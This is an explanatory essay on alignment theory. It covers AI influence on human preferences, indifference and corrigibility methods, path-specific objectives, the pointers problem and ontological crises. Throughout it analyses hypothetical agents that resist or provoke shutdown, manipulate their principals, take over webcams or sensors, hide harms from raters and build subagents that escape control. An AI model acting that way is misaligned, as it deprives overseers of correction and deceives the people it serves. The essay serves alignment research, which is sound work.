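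Designers might instead use what people would endorse after careful reflection. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, discusses the related ideal that people should reach conclusions they would authentically endorse. It warns that a model would have to predict what people would endorse, often from sparse data, and that acting on a poor prediction could undermine the autonomy the ideal is meant to protect.

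Kanwal and Tran combine several tests. They think AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, so they propose to limit how. Their system tries to improve the person's well-being subject to five constraints, which the drug shows to be of unequal strength:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values. The drug passes, because it leaves only one desire.
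- *Reflective endorsement* requires the person to approve of the course of events at the end. The drug passes.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids making the person's factual beliefs less accurate. The drug may pass, since it need not change any beliefs.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. The drug fails, but only while the system is unsure.
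- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the system may change preferences. The drug fails if the limit is low enough.

Most of the work therefore falls to bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran measure it against a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention. If *d* is a distance between preference states, the influence of a policy $\pi$ at step *t* is

$$\Delta_t = d\left(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right).$$

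Each $\Delta_t$ must stay below a maximum, and their sum must stay within a budget *B*. These limits apply to the size of a change, regardless of whether it is welcome. Since the sum counts the distance at every step, a change of 0.1 that lasts 100 steps uses 10 units of the budget, while a change of 1 that lasts one step uses only 1. The budget therefore treats a good education as a large influence, because its effects last. It can also miss harmful influence, because the formula compares averages. A policy that pushes a person to one of two opposite extremes with equal probability may register as no influence.

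Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline and the limits are moral choices. For a teaching system, they suggest comparing its influence with that of a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction.

### Measured shifts in preferences

The best evidence that AI assistants change preferences comes from a randomized trial with 2,028 UK adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. To control the strength of this trait, they adjusted the model's internal activity directly. Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

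In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who had used the relationship-seeking versions ended the month 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, adjusted for their initial answers. They also reported more sadness when conversations ended. The researchers found no benefit to their emotional or social health.

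About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. The effects on attachment and the wish for future companionship were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and typical models released in 2025 were close to that level. In a separate group, a single conversation had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship a month later.

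Participants might have discovered that AI companionship suited them, which would be learning and not a change in what they value. The fading enjoyment and the lack of any benefit count against this explanation, but not decisively. The main measure was what people said they intended to do, and the researchers set the warmth, so no model adjusted its behavior to change anyone. The trial shows that an assistant can make people want more of its companionship without making them better off. A system trained to maximize future use could exploit this.

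*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that language models are shifting human language towards their own patterns, and clinical reports of delusions associated with long AI conversations. It describes the power of newer, more autonomous systems to reshape preferences as poorly understood.

The older evidence on social media and recommender systems is less direct. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed shifted the emotions users expressed. In a randomized study before the 2018 US election, people who stopped using Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Other research found that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. These studies measured moods, opinions and consumption, which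 can all change while a person's underlying preferences stay the same. Earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, from 2022, did estimate how a recommender shifts preferences, but only in simulated users.

Kirk and colleagues could attribute the change to the AI because they randomly assigned people to different versions of it. If a successor serves everyone, there is no unaffected group for comparison. Its operators would have to estimate what people would have wanted without it, and the best available estimate might come from the successor's own world model.

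## Deciding as if one could not influence the goal

Limiting a successor's influence on people is hard, because any successor that helps them will change them. Another approach is to remove its reason to use that influence. Under *indifference*, an agent gains nothing from influencing a chosen variable, such as its own goal. It plans as though its actions had no effect on what that goal turns out to be. An indifferent farm machine would still predict that the drug changes what the farmer wants, but it would gain nothing from the change.

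*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard with a finger on a detonator. The detonator gives little protection, because a very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to detonation, so that it has no reason to take control of either.

### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

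Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyze a shutdown button that switches an agent from its normal utility function to one that rewards shutting down. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth *c*, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 point of the value of normal operation, the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9:

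- Leaving the programmers alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*.
- Preventing the press is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*.
- Causing the press is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*.

The agent prevents the button press if *c* is below 7.75 and causes it if *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general, and warn that an agent eager for shutdown might do harm to get its programmers to press the button. Setting *c* to 10, the value of normal operation, removes both motives.

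Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend this to any planned change of goal. When the goal changes from *R* to *R′*, the agent receives a single *corrective reward*

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R'),$$

where $V^*(R)$ is the most it could still have expected under the old goal and $V(R')$ is what it expects under the new one. Its total expectation after the change is therefore $V^*(R)$, as if nothing had changed. It pursues *R* until the change and *R′* afterwards, and gains nothing by preparing for *R′* in advance.

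In their example, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later earns a reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. If it gets no corrective reward between the two jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, which raises its expected reward per guest from about 0.5 to 0.99. With the corrective reward, it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

Another of their methods makes an agent act as though some event could never happen. If the agent receives the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it has done, it will bet on tails at any odds, even though its beliefs about the coin are accurate.

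### Removing a causal path

As with feedback tampering, an agent's action can raise its score along one causal path through the world and another through its goal. A corrective reward cancels the gain from the path through the goal. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove that path from the agent's calculation instead. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The method has four steps:

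1. Divide the state of the world into a delicate part, *Z*, and the rest, *S*.
2. Choose a default action, $\bar a$, and estimate how *Z* would develop if the agent took it.
3. For each possible action *a*, predict how *S* would develop if the agent took *a* but *Z* developed as it would under the default.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected score in this hypothetical world.

An ordinary agent maximizes $E[U(S_a, Z_a)]$, where the subscripts show that both parts depend on its action. With a *path-specific objective*, it maximizes

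$$E[U(S_{a, Z_{\bar a}},\, Z_{\bar a})].$$

Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control *Z*, because no causal path leads from its action through *Z* to its score.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate calculates as if they would stay on the path whatever it did, so it takes the long way. This agent does not try to change *Z*, but it adapts when *Z* changes. If the person falls in by accident, it calculates from their new position and takes the short way.

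Several earlier designs are special cases of this approach. An agent that scores the future with its present reward function treats that function as delicate and holds it at its present value. Counterfactual reward functions instead use the value *Z* would have under a default policy. When *Z* is a person's preferences, choosing the default also means choosing which version of the person's preferences counts.

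An agent with no motive to influence the goal can still influence it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific objectives, in a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and stability is hard to prove. If ordinary good service happened to make the farmer dependent on the machine, an indifferent machine would have no reason to prevent it.

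The hypothetical world is also hard to estimate. Nobody can observe a farm where the machine did its work for a year while the farmer's mind developed as if the machine had done nothing. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments cannot in general determine such effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

### An agent embedded in its own utility function

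In 2017, Demski described a case where the person the agent might influence is hypothetical, and he returns to it when clarifying *The Pointers Problem*. The AI's built-in goal is to do what an imaginary human society would decide after deliberating under ideal conditions, which is one proposal for pointing an AI at extrapolated human values. The AI cannot simulate this society, so it has to reason about what it would decide.

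The AI then works out that the society would contain an exact copy of the AI. The society may have realized that it is a thought experiment for guiding a real machine, and simulated the real world, including the AI, to see where its decisions lead. Demski supposes that the copy could break out of this simulation and control the society's deliberation. The AI would then seem to have a reason to make the society decide in favor of whatever is easiest for the AI to provide.

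This AI is an observation-utility agent with no reward signal to seize. But it has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation one has not carried out. Someone without a computer may be unsure of the billionth digit of π, although the definition of π determines it. Similarly, the AI has a complete definition of its utility function but doesn't know what scores the function gives.

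Applying the present utility function solves the easy problem of wireheading because the agent's choice cannot change that function. Here, the function depends on what the copy does, and the copy does whatever the AI does. The AI's choice therefore helps determine its present function, and the AI may take this into account when choosing. This is the hard problem again, with an imaginary society in place of the farmer.

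Whether the AI acts on this motive depends on its decision theory. Under both main theories, agents should maximize expected utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the theories differ on the kind of independence required between an agent's acts and the states of the world. An agent using *evidential decision theory* weighs outcomes by how probable they are given that it performs the act, while one using *causal decision theory* counts only the act's effects.

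Suppose the copy could take control by sending a certain message, which has no effect in the real world except to waste 0.1 points of effort. The society would decide in favor of healthy soil if left alone, and in favor of something trivial if the copy took over:

| The AI's plan | Value if the copy leaves the society alone | Value if the copy takes control |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the soil | 0.6 | 0 |
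| Supply the trivial thing | 0 | 1 |
| Send the message and supply the trivial thing | −0.1 | 0.9 |

An evidential agent reasons that its copy will do whatever the agent itself does. Sending the message is then worth 0.9 and restoring the soil 0.6, so the agent sends the message. A causal agent reasons that a message in the real world cannot affect an imaginary society. However likely it thinks a takeover is, sending the message, the third plan, is always 0.1 worse than the second, so it never does so. If it knows this about itself, it expects the same of its copy and restores the soil. Causal reasoning therefore has the same result as indifference, without a special rule.

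### Doubts about the causal answer

Demski had already studied a simpler case in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. Half of a group of robots gain 10 points from smoking, and the other half lose 1. A hunter destroys every robot of the first kind, whether it smokes or not, and a destroyed robot loses 100 points. The robots use their utility functions to make decisions but do not know which kind they are. If only smoke-lovers smoked, an evidential smoke-lover would treat smoking as proof that it will be destroyed and usually abstain, although abstaining would not save it. A causal smoke-lover smokes and gains the 10 points. Demski admitted that robots that do not know their own utility functions are badly designed. The AI with the imaginary society has a more plausible reason for not knowing its utility function, because it lacks the computing power to work it out.

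Johannes Treutlein replied with a version where causal reasoning seems to fail. The robots no longer care about being destroyed. A smoke-lover that smokes gains 10 points if the hunter then destroys it, but loses 90 if it survives, because it becomes ill. A causal smoke-lover that thinks it is equally likely to be either kind of robot expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 from smoking, so it abstains. But the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so it would have gained 10 by smoking. An evidential smoke-lover correctly chooses to smoke, because only smoke-lovers make that choice, which is therefore evidence that the hunter will destroy it. Another commenter defended the causal answer, arguing that a robot without introspection should not rely on information about itself that the problem does not give it.

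Demski responded that an agent should be able to learn about its utility function from its own choice without believing that the choice controls that function. He sketched a rule that combines causal and evidential decision theory but considered it too ad hoc. In *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT*, he argues that the two theories agree when an agent has enough self-knowledge, so the advantage of causal reasoning may depend on how much of that knowledge the agent lacks.

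Demski notes that theorists often add a node to the causal diagram for the result of the agent's algorithm, with arrows to both the agent's act and any simulation of it. This node lets a causal agent cooperate with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players both do better if neither betrays the other. But if the AI regards itself as choosing the result of its algorithm, the exact copy's message becomes an effect of that choice, so the AI sends the message and causal reasoning no longer provides protection.

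### The very hard problem of wireheading

Demski accepts that designers might deal with such cases one at a time, for example by keeping copies of the AI out of the imaginary society. The *very hard problem of wireheading* is the hard problem plus the assumption that manipulation will be possible whatever anyone does. He doubts it has a perfect solution, but thinks there should be some elegant account of what it means to serve someone without manipulating them, even when one could.

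The best proposal he has seen, which he thinks came from Armstrong, is for the agent to remove the manipulative causal paths from its model before it decides. The first difficulty he raises is that he does not know how to identify those paths. The farm machine cannot report a soil test without affecting what the farmer wants done. If its designers delete every path through the farmer's mind, it gains nothing by reporting the result truthfully. Deleting only the manipulative paths requires a definition of manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues avoid defining it by treating a whole variable as delicate, but they accept that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

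The result can also depend heavily on the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before considering any particular plan. Suppose people adopt whatever values the agent suggests. With the paths frozen, the "human values" it serves are a mixture of everything it might have suggested, weighted by the probability of each suggestion. If the agent assigned a 70% probability to recommending large harvests and 30% to recommending idle fields, it would serve a 70:30 mixture of the two, regardless of what the farmer valued before. A fixed default, such as saying nothing, would prevent the agent's predictions about its own behavior from determining which values it serves. But people this easily influenced might then hold whatever values their last adviser gave them.

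Demski also objects that the edited model may predict things that cannot happen. Suppose an AI must not manipulate Sally, its creator, so it plans as though she were immune to persuasion. Ben is in the same room and is just as easy to persuade as Sally really is. If a speech has even odds of persuading both of them or neither, the edited model gives a probability of 0.5 to Ben being persuaded while Sally is not, which is impossible. The AI might use the speech to send Ben away for tools, expecting Sally to stay and watch a pump, and find that both have left.

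Under a path-specific objective, the agent ignores its influence on *Z* both when it scores outcomes and when it predicts the rest of the world, as with the person on the path to the ice cream. The resulting false predictions are part of what removes its motive to influence *Z*. Suppose the AI instead predicted people's behavior with the true model and used the edited one only to score outcomes. It would then foresee that Sally will leave, but if persuading her would also stop her from blocking a high-scoring plan, it would again gain by persuading her.

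### Successors that are not indifferent

A perfectly indifferent agent may still build another agent that is not indifferent. Soares and colleagues require an agent to create subagents and successors only if these also obey shutdown commands, but they found no design that met this and their other requirements. An agent fully compensated for a button press gains nothing from the button, so it has no reason to give its subagents one. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting corrective rewards from its own design.

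*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the agent would expect on reaching the point where someone could press the button. The agent may still gain by avoiding that point or by turning itself into an agent without a button.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare such compensation with *causal indifference*, Taylor's improved version. A causally indifferent agent evaluates its plans as if something outside its control set the human's instruction. It therefore has a reason to prepare for either instruction, and to avoid building a subagent that ignores the button, because such a subagent would leave it unprepared for a shutdown. It still has no reason to make sure that the human is well informed when giving the instruction.

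The same gap can appear when the delicate variable is the farmer's preferences. Suppose an indifferent machine builds harvesting drones and tells them to keep the farmer's approval high. The drones may learn to manipulate the farmer. The machine's calculation ignores any effect on the farmer's preferences, so it gains nothing from the manipulation but also has no motive to build safer drones.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with an incentive to protect the reward function that encodes its shutdown behavior, and so to pass that behavior on to its successors. The guarantee depends on several formal conditions and on physical safeguards in how people build the agent. The paper also cites later work showing that such requirements sometimes cover less than a designer would want.

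## Values that depend on things no one observes

A farm machine with no reason to manipulate anyone still needs a goal. The farmer cares about the soil and the stream, but the machine receives only camera images, sensor readings and ratings. An *environmental goal* is a goal about the outside world rather than the agent's own input.

### Wanting the diamond and not the picture

The article *ontology identification* considers about the simplest environmental goal possible, turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is precisely defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the goal involves no subtle human values. Yet nobody knows how to give this goal even to AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power. If its designers tell it to seek pictures of diamonds, it will take control of its webcam and show itself pictures. They can't tell it to count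 diamonds either, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs and there is no general rule for finding the atoms in them.

A goal about observations does have the advantage that it never needs translating when the agent revises its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) points out that the set of possible observations stays the same however much that model changes. A goal about diamonds, by contrast, works only while the agent's model includes diamonds.

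In a research agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems, Taylor and colleagues (2016) ask how to train a system to put a sandwich in a room. The designers might give it a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The resulting data would fit the intended goal no better than the goal of fooling all three at once, for instance with a printed photograph, a rock of the right weight and a trick on the person. More elaborate sensors are harder to fool, but a capable enough system will still fool them. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would give a low score to a plan for fooling every sensor, even if it found one.

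Designs like Dewey's and Hibbard's would do this if someone could supply a format for states of the world, a prior over utility functions, and a rule that connects utility functions to evidence. Value reinforcement learning helps with the rule but not with the format or the prior. Taylor and colleagues suggest starting from a single state *G* that certainly contains a sandwich, because the designers put one in the room while the system watched. The system summarizes each state *S* of its world model as a short list of features, $\phi(S)$, and prefers states whose features are close to those of *G*:

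$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert.$$

Whether this works depends on the features. If the system picks features that help it predict future observations, a real sandwich and a photograph will have different features, because moving the camera would expose the photograph. But a delusion box can imitate a sandwich from every angle. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose also requiring the features to change slowly. Just before the system enters the box, it could still back out and see an empty table, so its features are far from those of *G*. If they are 10 units away and no step can move them by more than 1, the system's first moments in the box will score badly. After ten steps, however, the features could reach those of *G*, so a patient system might still use the box. The proposal is a sketch, and Taylor and colleagues say it needs more work.

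Demski takes up the same problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, with the machine that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. A classifier that reads the machine's world model is attractive partly because the machine can relearn it from the old examples whenever the model changes. But relearning does not remove the unwanted concept, which covers only the situations that people labelled in training. Demski proposes having people judge the machine's hypotheses as well as its examples. The machine could invent a world where a bridge crosses a river and nobody has ever labelled anything. This is a bridge under the intended concept but not under the unwanted one, so a person's answer can distinguish the two.

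To ask such questions, the machine has to explain its learned model in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself. People also supply the answers, so the concept "whatever people would call a bridge if asked" fits the invented cases as well as the real ones. Invented cases therefore rule out one bad hypothesis but not this similar one.

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, describes the task as pointing an agent at a hidden cause of its observations. In its toy version, the goal is to have an apricot on a plate. During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that it earns a reward only when there is an apricot. They then lift the restriction, which gives the agent easier ways to get the reward without one. An ordinary learner would switch to these. A solution would be a way to train an agent that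 keeps pursuing the apricot and uses its new powers to do so more effectively.

One approach is to identify the apricot within a causal model of the environment. Another is to train the agent not to tamper, using a second signal that marks fake successes, then switch that signal off and test whether the agent also avoids new kinds of tampering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, comments in the article that the causal approach is deeper. If a stranger interfered with the reward button, an agent that wanted the apricot would probably behave as before, while an agent that had only learned not to interfere might not.

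### Wentworth's model

Pointing at a hidden cause assumes that the designers can say which cause they mean. Wentworth's model in *The Pointers Problem* shows why this is difficult even for a principal with no human weaknesses. The principal is an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. Its world model is a causal network, a set of variables *X* joined by arrows from causes to effects. It chooses the action *a* that maximizes

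$$E[u(X) \mid do(a)],$$

where $do(a)$ means that only the action's effects count, as in causal decision theory.

Hardly any of the variables in *X* are observations. Light reaches the farmer's eyes, and the farmer infers trees, neighbors and soil from it. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The utility function takes the trees, neighbors and soil as inputs, so it is a function of latent variables.

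The model also has to fit inside the agent's head while describing a much larger world. Wentworth's agent does this with *lazy evaluation*, in which a program stores a rule for calculating results and calculates each one only when it needs it. For example, a short program can define the list of all whole numbers without writing out more than a few of them. Similarly, the agent can have a general model of people and fill in a particular person only when a decision depends on them.

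Nor does the agent ever have to calculate its total utility, because a choice depends only on the difference between the options. Suppose the farmer's utility is a sum with one term for each person's welfare,

$$u(X) = f(X_1) + f(X_2) + \dots + f(X_n),$$

and the choice of where to drain a field affects only person 3. If draining to the north would leave that term at 4 and draining to the south would leave it at 6, the farmer should drain to the south, whatever the other terms are. The farmer can therefore value the welfare of people they will never meet or think about. Those people have terms in the sum, although the farmer never works them out.

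Two claims about this agent both seem true but are hard to reconcile. The first is that it values the actual state of the world, not its own estimate of it. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, and even a convincing forged letter would not fulfil that hope. They may never find out whether the friend is happy. In general, expected utility is the agent's estimate of its utility, and it may never learn the actual utility.

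The other claim is that the inputs to the agent's values exist only in its model. People cared about trees and about one another before anyone knew of quantum fields, so their values do not take a complete physical description of the world as input. People can also be wrong about what the world contains. Someone who believes in ghosts, for example, may want them to be happy. If the inputs to utility are parts of a model that may not match the world, it is hard to see how utility can depend on the world's real state.

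Wentworth therefore defines the pointers problem as finding "what functions of what variables (if any)", in the environment or in some other world model, "correspond to the latent variables in the agent's world-model". Wentworth also asks what such a correspondence would consist of, and how to turn it into an objective for an AI. The name comes from how the variables seem to the agent. To the farmer, "soil health" feels like a reference to something in the ground rather than a quantity in a model.

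### Learning such values from a person

Wentworth derives several failures from this model. In one, an AI tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a country that few journalists visit. The person would care about it a great deal, but the pictures don't show it, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The pictures of a few other worlds include news photographs of mass graves. The person ranks those worlds low, and the AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

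Suppose that, knowing all the facts, the person would give 7 to a peaceful world and 0 to a richer world with a genocide. If they see only the riches, they might give the second world a 9. An AI that maximizes these scores would choose the hidden genocide over peace. It can do this without trying to deceive anyone, because it doesn't know which details matter and has no reason to point them out. In the model's terms, it maximizes the person's estimate $E[u(X)]$ instead of $u(X)$. Wentworth adds that this diagnosis assumes a real $u(X)$ exists apart from the estimate, and whether it does depends on what the latent variables correspond to.

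An obvious repair is to borrow the method of observation-utility agents and evaluate plans directly. The AI would describe the actions it could take, and the person would rank those. The quantity to maximize is then

$$E_{\text{human}}[u(X) \mid do(\text{the AI's action})],$$

an expectation under the person's own model, because that is the only place where *u* has a definite meaning. This might work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited time. But suppose the machine asks a real farmer whether to release an engineered bacterium into the soil. The farmer cannot think through all the consequences, and may have false beliefs about bacteria. A medieval farmer would have had no place in their world model for the action at all.

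It is also unclear what would make the farmer's model accurate enough. People usually judge a model by how well it predicts observations, but this one has to estimate soil health well, and two models that predict the same observations can give different estimates of soil health.

An AI could instead watch what people do, but some of their values do not affect their behavior. Suppose the farmer cares about a stranger whom none of the farmer's choices will ever affect. Removing the stranger's term from the sum above would not change those choices, so no record of them can show that the term exists. Donations to charity are some evidence of concern for distant people, but only for people the donor expects to help. A successor with greater reach may be able to affect the stranger's life, and the missing term would then matter.

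Behavior is ambiguous even about things that the farmer does affect. Take any utility function over latent variables and define a new one by

$$u'(o, a) = E[u(X) \mid o, a],$$

where *o* is everything the agent will ever observe and *a* is everything it will ever do. This averages out the latent variables, and every plan has the same expected value under *u′* as under *u*. A farmer who values healthy soil therefore behaves exactly like one who values the observations that go with healthy soil. But if a machine could fake those observations perfectly, only the second farmer would want it to.

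### The problems that Demski separates

Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed about which problem it mainly described. To clarify *The Pointers Problem*, Demski separates five related problems, all of which matter because of Goodhart's law.

- *Amplified values*: people cannot evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what it would mean to apply their values better than they can themselves.
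- *Compressed pointers*: designers cannot write out human values, so they need a small amount of information that will lead a system to learn them.
- *Identifiability*: many combinations of values, beliefs and irrational habits fit the same behavior, even with unlimited data.
- *Ontology mismatch*: a system that knew a person's exact values might still be unable to pursue them, because its own model describes the world in different terms.
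- *Manipulation*: this is the hard problem of wireheading, which could remain even after designers had solved identifiability and ontology mismatch.

According to Demski, Wentworth mainly meant ontology mismatch and, to a lesser extent, amplified values. Most of Wentworth's examples illustrate other problems, which may be why readers disagreed. The ranked pictures and most of the trouble with ranked actions illustrate people's limited ability to evaluate them, and the stranger illustrates identifiability. Only the medieval farmer example clearly shows ontology mismatch, because the farmer's model has no place for the action.

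Proposals for amplified values usually define a better judge. In *debate*, for example, AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human, and the amplified opinion is the answer that would win an ideal debate. Wentworth replied to Demski that people probably never evaluate their values, and only compare options that differ in fairly simple ways. An amplified judge would then need to compare options that differ in more complicated ways, which is a more modest task than scoring a whole world.

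Even in very simple cases, an agent's behavior can fit more than one account of its values. A farmer who spreads compost may value healthy soil and choose sensibly, or may hate healthy soil and consistently choose the action that is worst by his own values. Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second account. Some theorems in decision theory recover a unique utility function from an agent's choices, but Demski points out that they require far more choices than anyone could observe, including choices between nonsensical options. People still judge one another's wishes correctly much of the time, so they must be relying on assumptions that don't come from the behavior they observe. Designers might be able to give an AI the same assumptions.

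### Understanding what a word refers to

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned whether finding the right variables would be difficult. A very capable AI will probably understand what people mean by their words. It may even understand what they would want those words to refer to if they were wiser and had more coherent concepts. The farmer could then say "soil health", and the machine would know which parts of its model correspond to it.

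Wentworth replied that the machine also has to do what the farmer means. Suppose an AI learns to maximize presses of a button, and someone promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. Even if the AI knows exactly what this person wants, it will be willing to give them a design with harmful side effects, as long as they are unlikely to notice the side effects before pressing the button.

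Ngo answered that this is a different problem. Wentworth had defined the pointers problem as finding the corresponding variables, and an English sentence can do that. Making an agent care about those variables is what Ngo would call the motivation problem. Ngo imagined talking to an alien about human happiness until both agree on what the word refers to, though the alien still doesn't care whether humans are happy. This is quite unlike helping a child who believes in ghosts. Ngo also objected that if a pointer must be enough to make an agent act, what counts as a pointer will depend on the agent. A command would be enough for an obedient alien, while another might need labelled examples or surgery on particular neurons.

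Wentworth responded that in all these cases, the command, the examples or the choice of neurons must pick out the intended thing and nothing else. The right variables may exist somewhere in an AI's model, but its designers still need a way to single them out. Wentworth agreed that getting an AI to follow a specification, once there is a good one, is not part of the pointers problem.

Ngo's distinction is sound. The fusion example is about motivation, since the AI in it understands the request. Language models now act sensibly on most everyday requests, although nobody has a theory of what "pass the butter" corresponds to inside them. At least for familiar objects and ordinary requests, this counts against Wentworth's view in 2020 that the pointers problem was the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

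But understanding alone doesn't determine which of several similar concepts a machine will pursue. A machine that understands the farmer well has both the concept "healthy soil" and the concept "soil that this farmer will call healthy". The designers' pointer has to select the first, and examples can easily fail to do this, as the labelled bridges show. Questioning the machine is a weak test, because it could explain "healthy soil" correctly whichever concept it was pursuing. Ngo could call this part of the motivation problem, but the designers would still have to solve it.

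Ngo's argument also depends on the words continuing to refer to the same things as the machine learns. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes how a pointer to a concept in a model can become ambiguous as the model learns more related abstractions. Suppose the machine starts with one variable for soil health and later replaces it with separate variables for fertility, structure and microbial diversity. If these had always risen and fallen together, the original pointer fits all of them equally well. But once the machine can change one without the others, the best plan may depend on which one the pointer refers to. The machine could ask which one the farmer meant, but the farmer may never have distinguished between them.

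## When the successor's model lacks the principal's concepts

When the farmer's machine replaces one soil variable with three, it is unsure which of them to serve. After a bigger change of model, there may be no new variable that corresponds to the old one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc describes an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent now predicts the world better, but its utility function gives no score to any state in the new model, so it cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

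His remedy is to keep the old utility function and build a map from the new model's states to the old ones. If $\phi(t \mid s)$ is the probability that the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *t*, the new utility function is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t).$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map, $\psi$, from the old states to the new ones, and looks for the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict the effect of an action *a* in the new model. It could translate its present state into the old model, work out the effect there and translate the result back. With good maps, this detour gives nearly the same answer as the new model:

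$$\psi\, T_{\text{old}}^{a}\, \phi \approx T_{\text{new}}^{a},$$

where $T^a$ is a table of the probabilities that action *a* leads from one state to another. The detour should also work in the other direction, and corresponding states should produce similar observations. A search program adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column shows what the map does to a less simple goal, in which each step to the right in the old corridor was worth 1 more.

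| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each old step was worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about even odds | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as intuition suggests it should. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too long for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. The search also returns the best maps it finds even if they are poor, so every state in the new model gets a score even when the agent's old concepts have no counterpart there. Slightly wrong scores may be more dangerous than nonsensical ones, because people are less likely to notice the change.

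Colthurst (2013) objects that even a good map may not give the agent the utility function it would want. Suppose a robot wants to reach the high end of a line with ten positions, then learns that there are a hundred. If each old position covers ten new ones, the robot gains nothing by moving from 40 to 49, then gains a full point by moving to 50. It seems more sensible for the score to rise steadily. A reader replied that de Blanc's map is probabilistic, so the scores can rise gradually, as they do on square 3 of the corridor. But the scores in the last column rise unevenly, by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, while a steady slope would rise by 0.75 each time.

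The old utility function does not determine which of these is right. Colthurst proposes giving the agent meta-preferences about utility functions, such as a preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple ones, and having it choose the most favored function that agrees with the old scores on average. The designer has to supply these meta-preferences too. For example, a robot that is cautious about risking one resource will not automatically be cautious about another it discovers later.

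### Ghosts

People keep their values through revolutions in physics because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, those values are defined on high-level models, which can stay the same when the underlying physical theory changes.

The problem is harder when the high-level object the principal cares about does not exist. In Wentworth's example, someone wants ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do for that person if there are no ghosts.

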